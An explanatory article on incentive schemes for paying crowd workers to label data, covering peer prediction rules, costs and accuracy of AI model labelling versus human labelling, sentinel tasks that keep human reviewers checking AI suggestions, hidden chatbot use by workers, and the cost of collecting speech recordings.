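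The rule becomes expensive when one answer is rare. For careful workers to earn 5 cents more per label than lazy ones, a point has to be worth about 16 cents if 20% of the images have a cat, but $2.53 if only 1% do. Workers can also end up owing money. To prevent this, Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a point to every payment, but then lazy workers get paid too. With cats in 20% of the images, a perfect worker would earn about 21 cents a label and a lazy one 16 cents.

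The peer truth serum instead pays more for matching on a rare answer, dividing the reward for a match by that answer's share of all answers. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes it as a generalisation of output agreement. If everyone labels the cat images perfectly, a match on "cat" earns 1/0.2 = 5 points and a match on "no cat" earns 1/0.8 = 1.25, for an average of 2. If everyone always answers "no cat", each match earns only 1.

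### What does the rule assume?

Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof covers yes-or-no questions that have a true answer, even though nobody knows it. The tasks have to be similar, and workers must not know who their partners are. The proof also assumes that careful workers are right more than half the time and that those who make no effort learn nothing about the image.

Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, studied a broad class of rules that work however the two workers' observations are related. They proved that, for yes-or-no questions, these rules require both workers to answer at least four of the same questions. A rule by Yuqing Kong achieves this minimum. It splits the four images into two pairs and pays only if the workers' answers vary together in both pairs. In the cat example, two perfect workers would earn something only about 10% of the time,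 because each pair would have to contain exactly one cat.

Workers can also have shades of opinion about a yes-or-no question. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that rules designed for two clear-cut impressions generally stop rewarding honesty when impressions vary by degree. Suppose workers call 20% of comments offensive. One of them reads a comment she finds rude but acceptable, and she expects 30% of others to call it offensive. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, answering "offensive" earns her 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 points on average, while her honest answer earns 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10. She earns more by calling it offensive because she expects others to do so more often than usual.

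In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem for rankings, such as rankings of chatbot replies. Their rule compares a worker's ranking with a randomly chosen peer's, rewarding each pair of replies that the two ordered the same way and penalising each pair they ordered differently. Four replies make six pairs, so two rankings that differ only by a swap of two adjacent replies score (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. They prove that, under several standard models of how people rank things, honesty gives a worker the best chance of reaching any given score. This is a stronger guarantee than the best average score, and it matters when a requester pays an all-or-nothing bonus.

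### Labels that are easy to confuse

With more than two labels, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can reward workers for merging some of them. Suppose half of a set of photographs show leopards, a quarter apes and a quarter monkeys. Workers always recognise leopards but tell apes from monkeys correctly only 60% of the time. Two honest workers match on 76% of photographs and would match on 37.5% by chance, so they average the difference, 0.385 points. If both call every ape and monkey an "ape", they always match, and chance agreement rises only to 50%. They then average 0.5 points, though their labels no longer distinguish apes from monkeys.

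*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) removes this temptation with a rule called correlated agreement. Two labels count as a match if, when one worker chooses the first, another is more likely than usual to choose the second. When one worker answers "ape", the chance that another answers "monkey" is 48%, compared with 25% normally, so the two labels match. Honest workers now also average 0.5 points.

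A worker who merges the labels by calling every monkey an ape no longer earns more than one who tries to tell them apart, but still earns as much. A requester who needs to distinguish whippets from greyhounds could have the same problem. Shnayder and colleagues proved that no rule of this kind can solve it using only knowledge of which labels tend to occur together.

Overlapping labels seem to be common. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave one another. The simpler rule's condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with four or five. A requester can learn from the answers which labels overlap, but the number of tasks the proof requires grows with the cube of the number of labels, so ten breeds would need 125 times as many tasks as two.

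### Paying for predictions

In the original form of peer prediction, the requester needs to know more in advance. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) treats each answer as a forecast of what another person will answer. If 20% of images have a cat and workers are 90% accurate, an answer of "cat" implies a 65% chance that the next worker to label the image will also answer "cat", while an answer of "no cat" implies a 12% chance.

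The requester pays for the forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people earn the most on average by giving the probability they believe. One such rule pays 1 − (o − f)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the other worker answers "cat" and 0 otherwise. If the other worker is honest, a worker who sees a cat earns 0.77 on average by answering "cat" and 0.49 by answering "no cat".

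This rule still rewards lazy agreement. If both workers always answer "no cat", each earns 0.985, compared with an average of 0.86 when both are honest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment by Alice Gao and colleagues in which Mechanical Turk workers played a very simple peer prediction game over many rounds and could see what each combination of answers would pay. They soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, while people with no incentive to be truthful often told the truth. Labellers don't usually see a table of payments or get so many chances to adapt, so the experiment probably exaggerates the risk. It also tested an older type of rule, without Dasgupta and Ghosh's deduction.

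*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a scoring method in which each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. Answers score higher when they turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose people predict, on average (using a geometric mean), that 25% of the group will call a comment offensive, and 40% do. "Offensive" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and "not offensive" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. People also earn points for predicting accurately. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about others' opinions. Someone who finds the comment offensive will expect that view to be more common than the group predicts, so she does best by answering honestly, even if she thinks she is in the minority.

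A drawback of the truth serum for labelling is that it asks two questions about each item. Its guarantee also depends on a very large number of people answering them, while requesters usually buy three to five labels per item. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that a later version works with small groups, but that workers can earn the maximum by all giving the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that people can make the predictions well, because people tend to reason badly about probabilities.

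### Does the truth serum work on people?

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested Prelec's method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. People whose pay depended on their truth serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items. This is good evidence that the method can reduce exaggeration, but requesters also need labellers to put in effort.

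Shaw, Horton and Chen's 2011 comparison of 14 incentive schemes comes closer to a labelling job. Workers in the control group averaged 2.08 correct answers. The two best schemes, the truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers, each added nearly half a correct answer, an improvement of more than 20%.

It is hard to say why these two schemes worked. The researchers told workers about the truth serum, but workers may not have understood it. Simply hearing that the requester would reward honesty, or having to think about other people's answers, may have made them more careful. The schemes' true effects are also probably somewhat smaller than they appeared, because these were the best two of 14 schemes in a single experiment.

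### Agreeing on something easier

Dasgupta and Ghosh's deduction removes the reward for giving the same answer every time, but workers can also coordinate on an irrelevant feature that varies between images. Suppose half the images were taken indoors, whether or not they show a cat. If two workers answer "cat" for every indoor image and "no cat" for the rest, they always match on the same image and match on different images half the time. They average 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, more than the 0.32 they would earn by labelling perfectly.

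Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this problem affects every rule that uses only workers' reports and needs no prior knowledge of how their observations are related. Under any such rule, all the workers would in some situations earn more, after allowing for effort, by reporting an easy-to-observe shared signal. The requester can't tell from the answers whether workers are reporting on cats or on something else they can all see.

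They therefore recommend having a trusted person check some of the work. The requester could pay for the rest by peer prediction or with a fixed amount. They proved that the fixed payment requires no more checks than any peer prediction rule they examined. It also gives a stronger guarantee, because honesty is a worker's best choice whatever the others do.

Suppose a point is worth 50 cents and a worker values the effort of labelling an image properly at 1 cent. An expert checks some of the images, and the requester uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula to score the worker against the expert's labels. On checked images, a perfect worker averages 16 cents each, while one who reports whether the image was taken indoors averages nothing. If unchecked images earn a fixed payment, checking 6.25% of all images makes honest work worthwhile, because the average reward from checking (0.0625 × 16 = 1 cent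 per image) matches the value of the effort.

If the requester pays by peer prediction for the unchecked images, workers who coordinate on "indoors" earn 25 cents on each of them. Honest workers earn 16 cents on every image, or 15 after subtracting 1 cent for effort. The requester has to check 40% of the images for honesty to pay as well as coordination, because coordinating workers then average 0.6 × 25 = 15 cents per image. The peer payments make the checks less effective because they reward workers for giving the same answer as the group.

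Dasgupta and Ghosh had earlier called random checks very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate workers. The disagreement depends partly on whether workers have a low-effort signal to share, which Dasgupta and Ghosh's model rules out. Gao and colleagues also judge peer prediction by the worst case, in which everyone adopts the most profitable shortcut, though strangers who can't communicate may never settle on one. Still, checking 6.25% of 10,000 images would take 625 expert labels, which would cost about $313 at 50 cents each. That seems a reasonable price to avoid guessing whether workers will coordinate.

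Gold questions, expert checks and peer prediction are all less useful for matters of taste. Suppose opinion on each pair of chatbot replies splits 60–40, and the requester shuffles the order of the replies. Two honest workers would then match only two percentage points more often on the same pair than on different pairs. They would average 0.02 points, so the requester would have to make each point worth $2.50 to pay an average of 5 cents for honest work.

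### Can a requester discount the cheap signal?

Shnayder and colleagues correctly reply that workers have no reason to coordinate on a low-effort signal if honest labels would earn them more. But on yes-or-no questions, a shared signal that splits the images evenly earns an average of 0.5 points, the maximum possible under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Honest work can at best match that, and it takes more effort.

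*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) accepts that signals that take little effort to get are "devastating" to earlier methods, and proposes new methods for workers with different levels of expertise or effort. The approach assumes that workers who make more effort also know what a quick look would have shown them, so the requester can reward the additional information. Some of these methods require the requester to know the levels of expertise beforehand.

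When workers copy their answers from a chatbot, the requester can obtain that low-effort signal directly. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) have the requester label the items with a chatbot, group them by the chatbot's label, and apply correlated agreement within each group. Two workers who copy the same chatbot as the requester give the same answer to every item in a group, so they match as often on different items as on the same one and score zero.

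Honest workers earn points only for what they add to the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot is 90% accurate on the cat images, two perfect workers average about 0.15 points instead of 0.32. As the chatbot improves, their average falls towards zero, but by then the requester has less reason to pay people for the labels.

Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets of subjective labels and five types of language model. After accounting for the chatbot's labels, they found that people's answers were still related to one another, and more strongly than separate answers from the same model. This supports using the method against workers who copy some or all of their answers. In tests with simulated cheats, it was the most robust of the methods they compared. But separate answers from a model usually remained somewhat related too, so the method can't rule out subtler cheating, such as a worker who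 judges an image herself but answers "yes" if either she or the chatbot thinks so.

### Adjusting the payments

Hu, Liang and colleagues' 2018 method works without the requester knowing workers' skills or costs in advance. After each round, it estimates workers' accuracy from their labels, then uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to adjust payments according to how workers responded. It did well in simulations, including with workers who were still learning how to respond. But because it estimates accuracy from the pattern of answers, workers could still look accurate if they all reported the same signal that took little effort to observe.

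*A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (Chen and Golab, 2026) adjusts the balance between rewards and penalties. Workers who match the majority split a reward pool, and the rest split a penalty. If three of five workers answer "cat", a reward pool of 30 cents gives those three 10 cents each, and a penalty of 10 cents costs the other two 5 cents each.

The right ratio of rewards to penalties depends on the crowd. In one example with ten workers, four of whom always gave the more likely answer without looking, changing the ratio made honest work worthwhile. But with 11 workers, five of them lazy and the rest wrong 45% of the time, no ratio did. A larger reward doesn't always help, because lazy workers may collect more of it than honest ones. Chen and Golab assume an honest majority and leave out collusion, so their method doesn't address Gao and colleagues'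 criticism.

### Does any platform pay this way?

It is unclear whether any commercial labelling platform pays workers by peer prediction. The ESP game, an image-labelling game from 2004, used simple output agreement, rewarding two players for giving the same label. Ho and colleagues' proofreading bonus also depended on other workers' answers.

Platforms have more often used agreement to decide who gets work, as with Toloka's skill scores, than to set pay. This can affect a worker's income much as output agreement would, also rewarding workers for giving the answer everyone else is likely to give.

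Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would be harder to explain to workers. In the cat example, if an honest worker and her partner were each 90% accurate, she would gain a point on about 32% of images, lose one on 11% and get nothing for the rest. She would lose some of those points for correct labels, and the requester couldn't tell her which ones.

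## What happens to pay and quality when AI can do the labelling?

The payment rules described so far assume that people do the labelling. A requester can now have an AI model label the data instead, or give workers the model's answers to correct. Workers can also use a chatbot without telling anyone.

### Replacing workers with a model

In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT agreed with trained annotators more often than crowd workers did on several text tasks, at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026).

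Hakimi and colleagues ran a newer comparison on a harder job, detecting hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Workers on Prolific labelled 3,800 comments for $316, or 8.3 cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled almost 26,000 for $28, or 0.1 cents each. The researchers then trained small classifiers on each set and tested them against the crowd's majority votes on other comments. Three of the four types of classifier did better when trained on GPT-5.2's labels, one of them with an F1 score of 0.771 instead of 0.726. When both sets covered the same 3,800 comments, GPT-5.2's labels were clearly better for one type and about equal for the others. Much of the gain therefore came from being able to afford more labels.

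The wording of the question affected these results. Hakimi and colleagues asked both people and models whether a comment was about immigration, and then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. When they combined the two questions into one, GPT-5.2 labelled 30% of the comments as hostile instead of 22%. The classifiers trained on machine labels were also more confident when they were wrong. They were over 90% confident in 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A platform that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would therefore miss more of the errors made by classifiers trained on machine labels.

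*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) compared AI models with human labellers at deciding whether "they" in 174 Reddit comments meant a group, anyone of a certain kind, or one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, while crowd workers averaged about 69%. A majority vote among linguistics students and workers who claimed expertise in English, with about 13 people per comment, reached 86.2%. The only person who beat the model was a student who labelled about a quarter of the comments and scored 95.7%.

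The crowd labels cost $40.98 per 100. Hartmann excluded 23 of the 41 workers who claimed expertise, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable labels. The higher cost was partly due to a strict rule that kept only the more accurate half of those who passed an attention check. Some of the human errors were useful. The instructions classed "everyone" as plural but said that statements about all members of a group were generic. Workers' mistakes exposed this contradiction, while the models followed the instructions.

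Large models can cost about two-thirds as much as crowd workers. For a task that involved identifying opinions in text, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a crowd price of £0.41 (about 55 cents) per example for three labels. It estimates that a model run on the requester's own computers would cost at most a quarter of a cent, while GPT-5.2 Pro would cost 36 cents.

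A model can save people the slow work of drawing boxes and outlines on images. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) cites times ranging from 7 seconds for a person to draw a box around one object to 1.5 hours to outline everything in an image. At $8 an hour, the box would cost 1.6 cents and the fully outlined image $12. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) cites prices of 10 to 50 cents per box from the labelling company Scale AI, where the higher price covers complex scenes and checks by several people. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) describes a method in which a model draws the boxes and people judge only some of them, at a much lower estimated cost than fully manual labelling.

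All the accuracy figures depend on whose labels count as correct. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) measured only agreement, without choosing a correct answer. They gave the same instructions for 14 political science tasks to 13 models, 165 crowd workers and three doctoral students (themselves). On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the students' agreement with one another averaged 0.61 on the seven clearer tasks. All but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with the students. On the other seven tasks, the students averaged 0.28 and these models scored 0.29 to 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did.

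The students had no training or practice round, so a trained team would probably have set a higher standard. But the models also disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that divided the students, which suggests that those texts or their instructions were unclear. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, the students' agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement with most of the recent models also rose, although two weaker models did worse with the longer instructions. Spending money on clearer instructions may be more worthwhile than spending it on more labels, whether people or models do the labelling.

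### Correcting machine labels with a small human sample

A requester who needs an overall figure can combine many machine labels with a few human ones. Suppose the requester wants to know what share of comments on a website is offensive. A model labels 23% of 10,000 comments as offensive. People label another 500, chosen at random, and the requester runs the model on those too. If the model flags 20 comments that people consider acceptable and misses 5 that they consider offensive, it overcounts by 15 in 500, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 20%.

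This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its variance, which can be written as

p(1 − p)/n + (r − d²)/m.

Here p is the share of items the model flags, r is its error rate, d is its overcount, n is the number of items with only machine labels, and m is the number with human labels. In the example, the combined estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 2.1 points. The 500 human labels alone would give a margin of 3.5 points, and the requester would need about 1,380 human labels to match the combined estimate.

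The benefit depends on how often the model is wrong. If it had wrongly flagged 60 of the 500 comments and missed 10, the method would still remove the bias, but the margin would be 3.3 points, hardly better than with human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that gives less weight to a poor model. With the right weight, the estimate is at least as precise as with human labels alone.

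The human labels may be wrong too. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes having an expert check a random subset of the items people have labelled. The requester uses the expert's answers to correct the human labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. The expert can check a larger share of the items on which people disagree, but must also check some on which they agree, in case they are all wrong. In tests with simulated data and real comments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, provided the non-expert labels were informative.

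These methods correct the total but not the individual labels. If the requester trains a model on the 10,000 comments, about 5% of the labels will still be wrong, and most of the errors will be false alarms. The human sample can show which kinds of comment are often mislabelled, so the requester can rewrite the instructions or send those comments to people.

Skipping the correction is risky even with a good model. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,361 social science hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing than another's. Labels from the best models in the study led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Newer models may do better. Correction methods reduced false findings to the expected rate but also missed many more real effects. With only 100 human labels and no machine labels, false findings occurred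 about 10% of the time.

### Why does paying for accuracy stop working?

Many labelling platforms let requesters show workers a model's label to accept or correct. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites 2025 research in which such suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and drew their answers towards the model's. In a paper summarised by Harvard D3, Dell'Acqua calls people's loss of attention when a model is very good "falling asleep at the wheel".

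Workers may also stop checking because it isn't worth the effort. In a 2025 paper, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school describe a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which a more reliable model makes human checking more expensive. Cachon explains in Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that workers know a careful review will rarely find anything. According to Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may accept the model's occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable model that keeps people alert.

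Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse the problem with a simple model. The AI is wrong with probability p. A worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also her chance of catching an error, and the effort costs her e²/2. If she earns R for each correct answer, her average gain per task is

R × (1 − p + pe) − e²/2.

More effort raises the worker's expected pay at the rate Rp and her costs at the rate e, so her best effort level is e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.5, the requester has to pay 0.5/p for each correct answer.

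| AI's error rate | Pay per correct answer | Accuracy with no checking | Accuracy with effort of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 units | 90% | 95% |
| 1% | 50 units | 99% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 500 units | 99.9% | 99.95% |

The effort costs the worker only 0.125 units. When the AI errs 1% of the time, a worker who accepts every suggestion earns 49.5 units per task, and one who makes the effort earns 49.75. Almost all the pay is for answers that the AI got right.

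Ordinary gold questions don't solve this, because the AI usually gets those right too. If the requester checks one task in ten and pays only for those, the reward for each has to be ten times as large.

Yin, Su and Li also prove that the expected payment grows without limit under any rule based only on accuracy, though possibly more slowly than in the table. But their proof assumes that a single rule must work at every error rate. A requester who knows the error rate can pay much less. In the same model, with an AI that errs 1% of the time, a bonus of 82 units for a perfect batch of 100 answers also leads to an effort of 0.5, and it costs about 50 units per batch, not per task. However, the requester has to know all 100 answers, and a worker who makes this effort still misses the bonus 39% of the time.

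### Sentinel tasks

Yin, Su and Li's solution needs fewer known answers. The requester mixes in sentinel tasks, where it knows the AI's suggestion is wrong, and pays a bonus for each one a worker corrects. It can create these tasks by altering a good suggestion, such as changing "greyhound" to "whippet", or by reusing real mistakes that people caught earlier.

If a share ρ of the tasks are sentinels and the bonus for catching one is b, the worker's best effort is ρ × b. With 5% sentinels and a bonus of 10 units, her best effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which means she catches half of the sentinels. The expected bonus is then 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 units per task, on top of any basic pay. The AI's normal error rate does not affect her effort or this cost.

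The AI's accuracy affects how much the requester pays for each corrected error. If a worker earns 25 units per 100 tasks and the AI is wrong 10% of the time, she fixes about five real errors per 100 tasks, at 5 units each. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, she fixes one error in every 200 tasks, at 50 units each. Sentinels make checking affordable, but when the AI is very accurate, it may be cheaper to leave the errors in.

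Yin, Su and Li tested the method only on simulated workers. One test used survey answers about the 2020 US presidential candidates' post-election messages, and another used data on protein structure. The full method used sentinels and collected human labels mainly where the AI was likely to be wrong. It cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data for estimates of the same precision. The simulated workers chose their effort by the formula above, and the savings could differ if real workers don't. In another version of the survey test, workers responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the requester expected, and the method still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives.

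### What if workers can spot the sentinels?

Sentinels motivate workers to check ordinary tasks only if workers believe any task could be a sentinel. Yin, Su and Li repeated the survey simulation with workers who underestimated by 20% the chance that an ordinary task was a sentinel. The method did somewhat worse but still beat the alternatives. In the example, this underestimate would lower effort from 0.5 to 0.4.

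In a harsher test, half of the planted errors are so crude that workers recognise them at a glance. Planted errors then make up only about 2.6% of the remaining tasks, so effort on those tasks falls by about half, to 0.26. Workers also collect the full bonus on every crude error, which raises the expected cost to 0.31 units per task. Real past mistakes are harder to recognise, but as with gold questions, the requester needs a large supply to avoid reusing them too often.

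On yes-or-no questions, workers can collect the bonus without checking anything by reversing every AI suggestion. They then get every sentinel right and earn 0.5 units per task, twice as much as a worker who makes the intended effort. Yin, Su and Li rule this out in their model by assuming that workers who don't find an error keep the AI's answer. In practice, the requester could add an equal number of gold questions with correct suggestions and deduct 10 units from the bonus for each one a worker gets wrong, so that reversing everything would earn nothing on average.

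A requester can also ask people to check only the items the AI often gets wrong. If the AI errs on 30% of these items, ordinary accuracy pay works again, because 1.67 units per correct answer is enough for an effort of 0.5. Nakamura and colleagues suggest disagreement between several models as one way to find such items. In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, sending only uncertain cases to people reduced human labour by 27% to 85%, depending on the type of content. Costs fell by 25% to 79% when the model ran on the company's own computers. The weakness of this approach is that nobody checks the items on which the AI is confident but wrong.

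### When workers use a chatbot without saying so

A worker paid by the task can finish more tasks by asking a chatbot for the labels. The requester then pays human rates for machine labels, which in the TikTok job would be about 80 times what the machine labels cost.

The best-known estimate comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023). The researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 each to summarise medical research abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries came from a language model. The two percentages come from a strict and a lenient cut-off on the same detector, and the uncertainty around them runs from 20% to 61%. The Next Web later applied the higher figure to the platform's workers in general, but the study covered only 46 summaries by 44 people, and summarising is a task that chatbots do especially well.

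*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger study run on Prolific that July, gave a similar estimate of chatbot use, about a third, based on 168 workers. The researchers then divided another 720 people into groups to test ways of preventing it. The estimate was 27.6% without any restrictions and 15.9% when they directly asked workers not to use a chatbot and showed the abstract as an image. Disabling copy and paste instead of showing an image worked equally well.

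These figures are a poor guide to chatbot use today. Veselovsky and colleagues expected them to become outdated quickly, because new tools could read images and work without copying and pasting. Requesters still use barriers such as disabling copying and pasting, as Nakamura and colleagues did for their crowd workers in 2026.

### How well does detection work?

Veselovsky and colleagues trained their 2023 detector on ChatGPT's summaries of a set of abstracts and on summaries of the same abstracts that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. It was 99% accurate on new summaries of those abstracts and 97% accurate on summaries of other abstracts. General-purpose detectors did much worse. GPTZero detected six of ten ChatGPT summaries, and OpenAI's detector at the time identified 26% of AI-written texts. The specialised detector's accuracy applies to one task and one generation of chatbots, so a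 requester would have to train and test a new detector for each job.

Even a good detector of chatbot use flags some honest workers. Suppose it catches 97% of workers who use a chatbot and wrongly flags 3% of those who don't. If a third of 1,000 workers use a chatbot, it flags about 323 of them and 20 honest workers. If only 5% do, it flags about 48 of them and 28 honest workers, so more than a third of those flagged are honest. A requester that rejects work on this evidence alone will refuse to pay some people who did the job properly.

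Records of what workers type and paste can help detect chatbot use. On Prolific, the detector flagged 55% of summaries by workers who had copied text, but only 9% of the others. But pasting doesn't prove that a worker used a chatbot. In the Mechanical Turk study, workers pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, and many were reusing parts of the original abstract. Disabling copy and paste also removes this evidence, which makes the remaining chatbot users harder to find. Asking workers afterwards is unreliable too. Of 31 people whose speed or pasted text revealed chatbot use, only 11 admitted it.

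Requesters can't use writing style to tell who produced a simple label, because the word "poodle" looks the same whether a person or a chatbot chose it. They have to rely on timing, other records of behaviour, or statistical methods such as the peer prediction rule that discounts agreement with a chatbot's labels.

### What does hidden chatbot use do to the data?

Chatbot use can improve individual answers. On Prolific, summaries that the detector attributed to AI kept 40% of the abstracts' important keywords, compared with 31% for the others. Among the summaries that seemed human, those by workers told directly not to use a chatbot kept fewer keywords. Requesters who only want correct dog breeds might therefore get better labels from workers who cheat, though they could get the same labels far more cheaply by using the model directly.

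The damage is greater when the requester needs independent answers. If two of three workers copy the same chatbot, they always outvote the third, so the majority vote is only as accurate as the chatbot. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, so is the majority, whereas three independent workers of the same accuracy would produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time. The copied labels also look more reliable than they are because they agree. The AI-written summaries on Prolific were much more alike than the human ones, so a developer collecting opinions or preferences could lose the variety it was paying for.

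Hidden chatbot use also undermines the human-labelled samples that requesters use to correct machine labels. In the offensive-comments example, the model overcounted by 3 points. If workers had copied a third of the "human" labels from the same model, the measured overcount would have been only 2 points. The corrected estimate would have been 21% instead of 20%, and its margin of error would have been too narrow.

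## How are voice recordings bought?

When a requester buys speech, the worker produces the data. A requester combines three people's labels for one photograph into a single label, but keeps three people's recordings of the same sentence separate and hopes they sound different, because a speech recogniser trained on one kind of voice tends to do worse with others. There is no single right recording, so paying speakers for matching one another makes little sense. Someone who knows the speaker may also recognise a recording, whereas the label "poodle" shows nothing about who chose it.

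### From prompt to approved clip

In scripted collection, an app shows the speaker a sentence. She reads it aloud, plays it back, records it again if she made a mistake, and submits it. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes about 3,000 hours of speech in five Kenyan languages, collected from 4,777 paid speakers. The app measured background noise before each recording, and reviewers listened to the recordings. Many contributors found it motivating to see how many of their clips reviewers had accepted or rejected.

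Three-quarters of the Kenyan recordings were unscripted. Speakers answered a question or described a picture for up to 90 seconds. Unscripted speech captures how people really talk, including when they switch between languages, but someone then has to transcribe it. For *WAXAL* (2026), another large collection of African speech, paid local experts transcribed only 10% to 17% of the audio. Two people independently transcribed over 30% of those utterances, and their versions differed by 4.8% of characters on average. Bonuses didn't help the Mechanical Turk workers who transcribed heavily accented speech, so the money is probably better spent finding transcribers who know the dialect.

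A noise check is easy to automate. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a set of Nigerian recordings, required a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 30 decibels, so the speech had to be at least 1,000 times as powerful as the background noise. Reviewers also listened to three to five clips from each reader in the test and development sets. The most common faults were background noise, poor microphones and low volume.

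Misreadings are harder to catch because someone has to compare the audio with the text, but software can narrow the search. For *AfriVox-v2* (2026), researchers ran a speech recogniser on recordings from two African collections and listened to the clips on which it made unusually many errors. They kept about 90% of the samples. Listening matters because a recogniser also makes more errors on unfamiliar accents, so a requester who deleted every clip it got wrong would lose some of the voices they most needed.

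Checking a sample of recordings takes less work than checking all of them. In *AfriSpeech-200* (2023), new speakers could record up to 200 clips as guests, and reviewers listened to 10 to 30 of them before allowing the speaker to earn money. Paid speakers had to pause after at most 200 more clips while reviewers checked a random 10%. Speakers lost access if reviewers voted down more than 30% of the checked clips. This rule catches very bad speakers but often lets mediocre ones continue. If a fifth of a speaker's clips are bad, she will pass a check of 20 clips about 91% of the time.

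Synthetic speech can pass all these checks, since a computer voice is clear and rarely misreads. In *Low Quality Russian Script Speech dataset. Synthesized voices*, a volunteer named Libra reported that 40% to 50% of the 100 to 200 Russian clips they had checked on Mozilla Common Voice, a volunteer project, were computer-generated. This is one person's judgement by ear of clips awaiting review, so it doesn't measure how much of the approved data is synthetic. A moderator's only immediate remedy was to ask volunteers to vote against such clips. But the votes are meant to record whether the audio matches the text, so a volunteer who judges only that will approve a synthetic voice.

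### What does an approved hour cost?

Abraham, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Speech Data for Low-Resource Languages from Low-Income Workers*, paid 36 people in India 1 rupee for each sentence they read in Marathi. Each person read 3,000 sentences, and together they produced 109.3 hours of speech. An hour of speech therefore cost about Rs 988, or roughly $15 at the time.

The requester also pays for checking. IISc, a science university in Bengaluru, has advertised work checking recordings at Rs 1 each, the same rate Abraham and colleagues paid for reading a sentence aloud. Suppose an hour of speech takes 1,000 sentences, and reading and checking each cost Rs 1 per sentence. If a share r of recordings fails the check, the requester needs 1,000/(1 − r) recordings to get an approved hour. That hour costs 2,000/(1 − r) rupees if the requester pays speakers for every recording,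 and 1,000 + 1,000/(1 − r) rupees if it pays them only for approved ones.

| Share rejected | Cost if every recording earns pay | Cost if only approved recordings do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Rs 2,105 | Rs 2,053 |
| 20% | Rs 2,500 | Rs 2,250 |
| 50% | Rs 4,000 | Rs 3,000 |

*WAXAL*'s reviewers rejected 5.1% of raw segments, so the first row is realistic for a well-run project. At that rate, the number of checks affects the cost more than the number of rejections does. Having two people check every recording raises the cost to about Rs 3,160. Checking only a tenth of the recordings lowers it to about Rs 1,100 but leaves most of the bad ones in. When 20% of recordings fail, paying only for approved ones saves the requester Rs 250 per hour, but the speakers lose that amount because they make 250 recordings without pay.

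A price "per hour" can also mean per hour of raw audio or per hour of validated speech. In Wanzare and colleagues' pilot, an hour of raw audio contained about 350 read sentences, but an hour of validated speech required 800 to 1,000. Silence probably accounts for much of the gap, since 350 sentences an hour is about ten seconds each, while the Marathi sentences averaged 3.6 seconds. Rejection alone would explain it only if more than half of the recordings had failed. A speaker paid per hour of approved audio may therefore have to work for two or three hours to earn one hour's pay.

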